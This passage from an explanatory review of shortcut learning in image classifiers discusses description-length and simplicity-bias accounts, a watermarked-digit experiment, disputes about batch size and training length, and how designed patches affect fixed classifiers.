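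As an invented example, suppose the object rule is always right but takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the cue rule. In a two-class task, a cue that is right 95% of the time requires 0.29 bits of corrections per image, so the object rule gives the shorter total description after about 35,000 images. If the cue is right 99% of the time, this takes about 124,000 images. If the cue is always right, the object rule never gives the shorter description.

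Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured digits with a small watermark at the edge. They estimated each rule's length from how quickly a network learned it, and used this to predict the dataset sizes at which networks would switch from one feature to another. The predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched more gradually than the theory predicts, probably because they could combine features.

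More training data didn't always make networks rely more on the digit. When the watermarks were highly predictive but came in many different patterns, networks relied most on the digit at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the watermark at larger ones. A complicated cue could therefore seem harmless in a small trial but cause errors after training on a much larger dataset.

### Where the accounts disagree

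The accounts make different predictions when the cue is larger than the object feature but no simpler. The availability and margin accounts both predict that the classifier will favour the cue, while simplicity bias gives no reason to expect it to prefer either. The test with the circle and square supports availability, since colour carried the information in both shapes and only their sizes differed.

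Researchers also disagree about how batch size, the number of images used for each weight update, affects shortcut learning. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) concludes that using the whole training set favours shortcuts, whereas small random batches favour strictly correct features. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that training can favour the cue with random batches too, although their proof requires large ones. The game-theory result assumes that a network already contains separate parts for different features. Training the same network with several batch sizes would test the claim directly. Batch size can't matter in the original linear example, because every image pushes the weights in the same direction.

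The predictions about longer training seem to conflict as well. Puli and colleagues' model still followed the cue after 50,000 passes, while LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulated networks eventually learned the object rule. The first model was trained repeatedly on the same 1,000 examples, so it could memorise the few in which the cue was wrong. The simulated networks received new examples at every step, so they couldn't do this. If this explains the difference, collecting more images in which the cue is wrong should help more than training longer on the same few.

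### Models that never trained on the cue

These accounts describe how a cue affects a network's weights during training, so they don't directly apply to a fixed model. A patch designed for a finished classifier can't have weakened what it learned about the object or encouraged it to memorise exceptions. In the linear example, a model trained without the cue until it reached a score of 10 would have an object weight of 10, so a wrong patch would have to contribute more than 10 to outweigh the object. When the cue was present in training, the object contributed only 1.

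Something like gradient starvation can still weaken a patch optimised only on images of its own class, because the classifier already uses the object to remove most of the error, which leaves a small gradient for the patch. This weakening is limited in Salman and colleagues' method, which changes each colour value by a fixed amount however small the gradient is.

The original training determined which patterns the classifier responds to strongly, and a designer can put those patterns into a patch. If the classifier's owners later retrain it on pictures that include the patch, it can also begin to learn to rely on the patch instead of the object.
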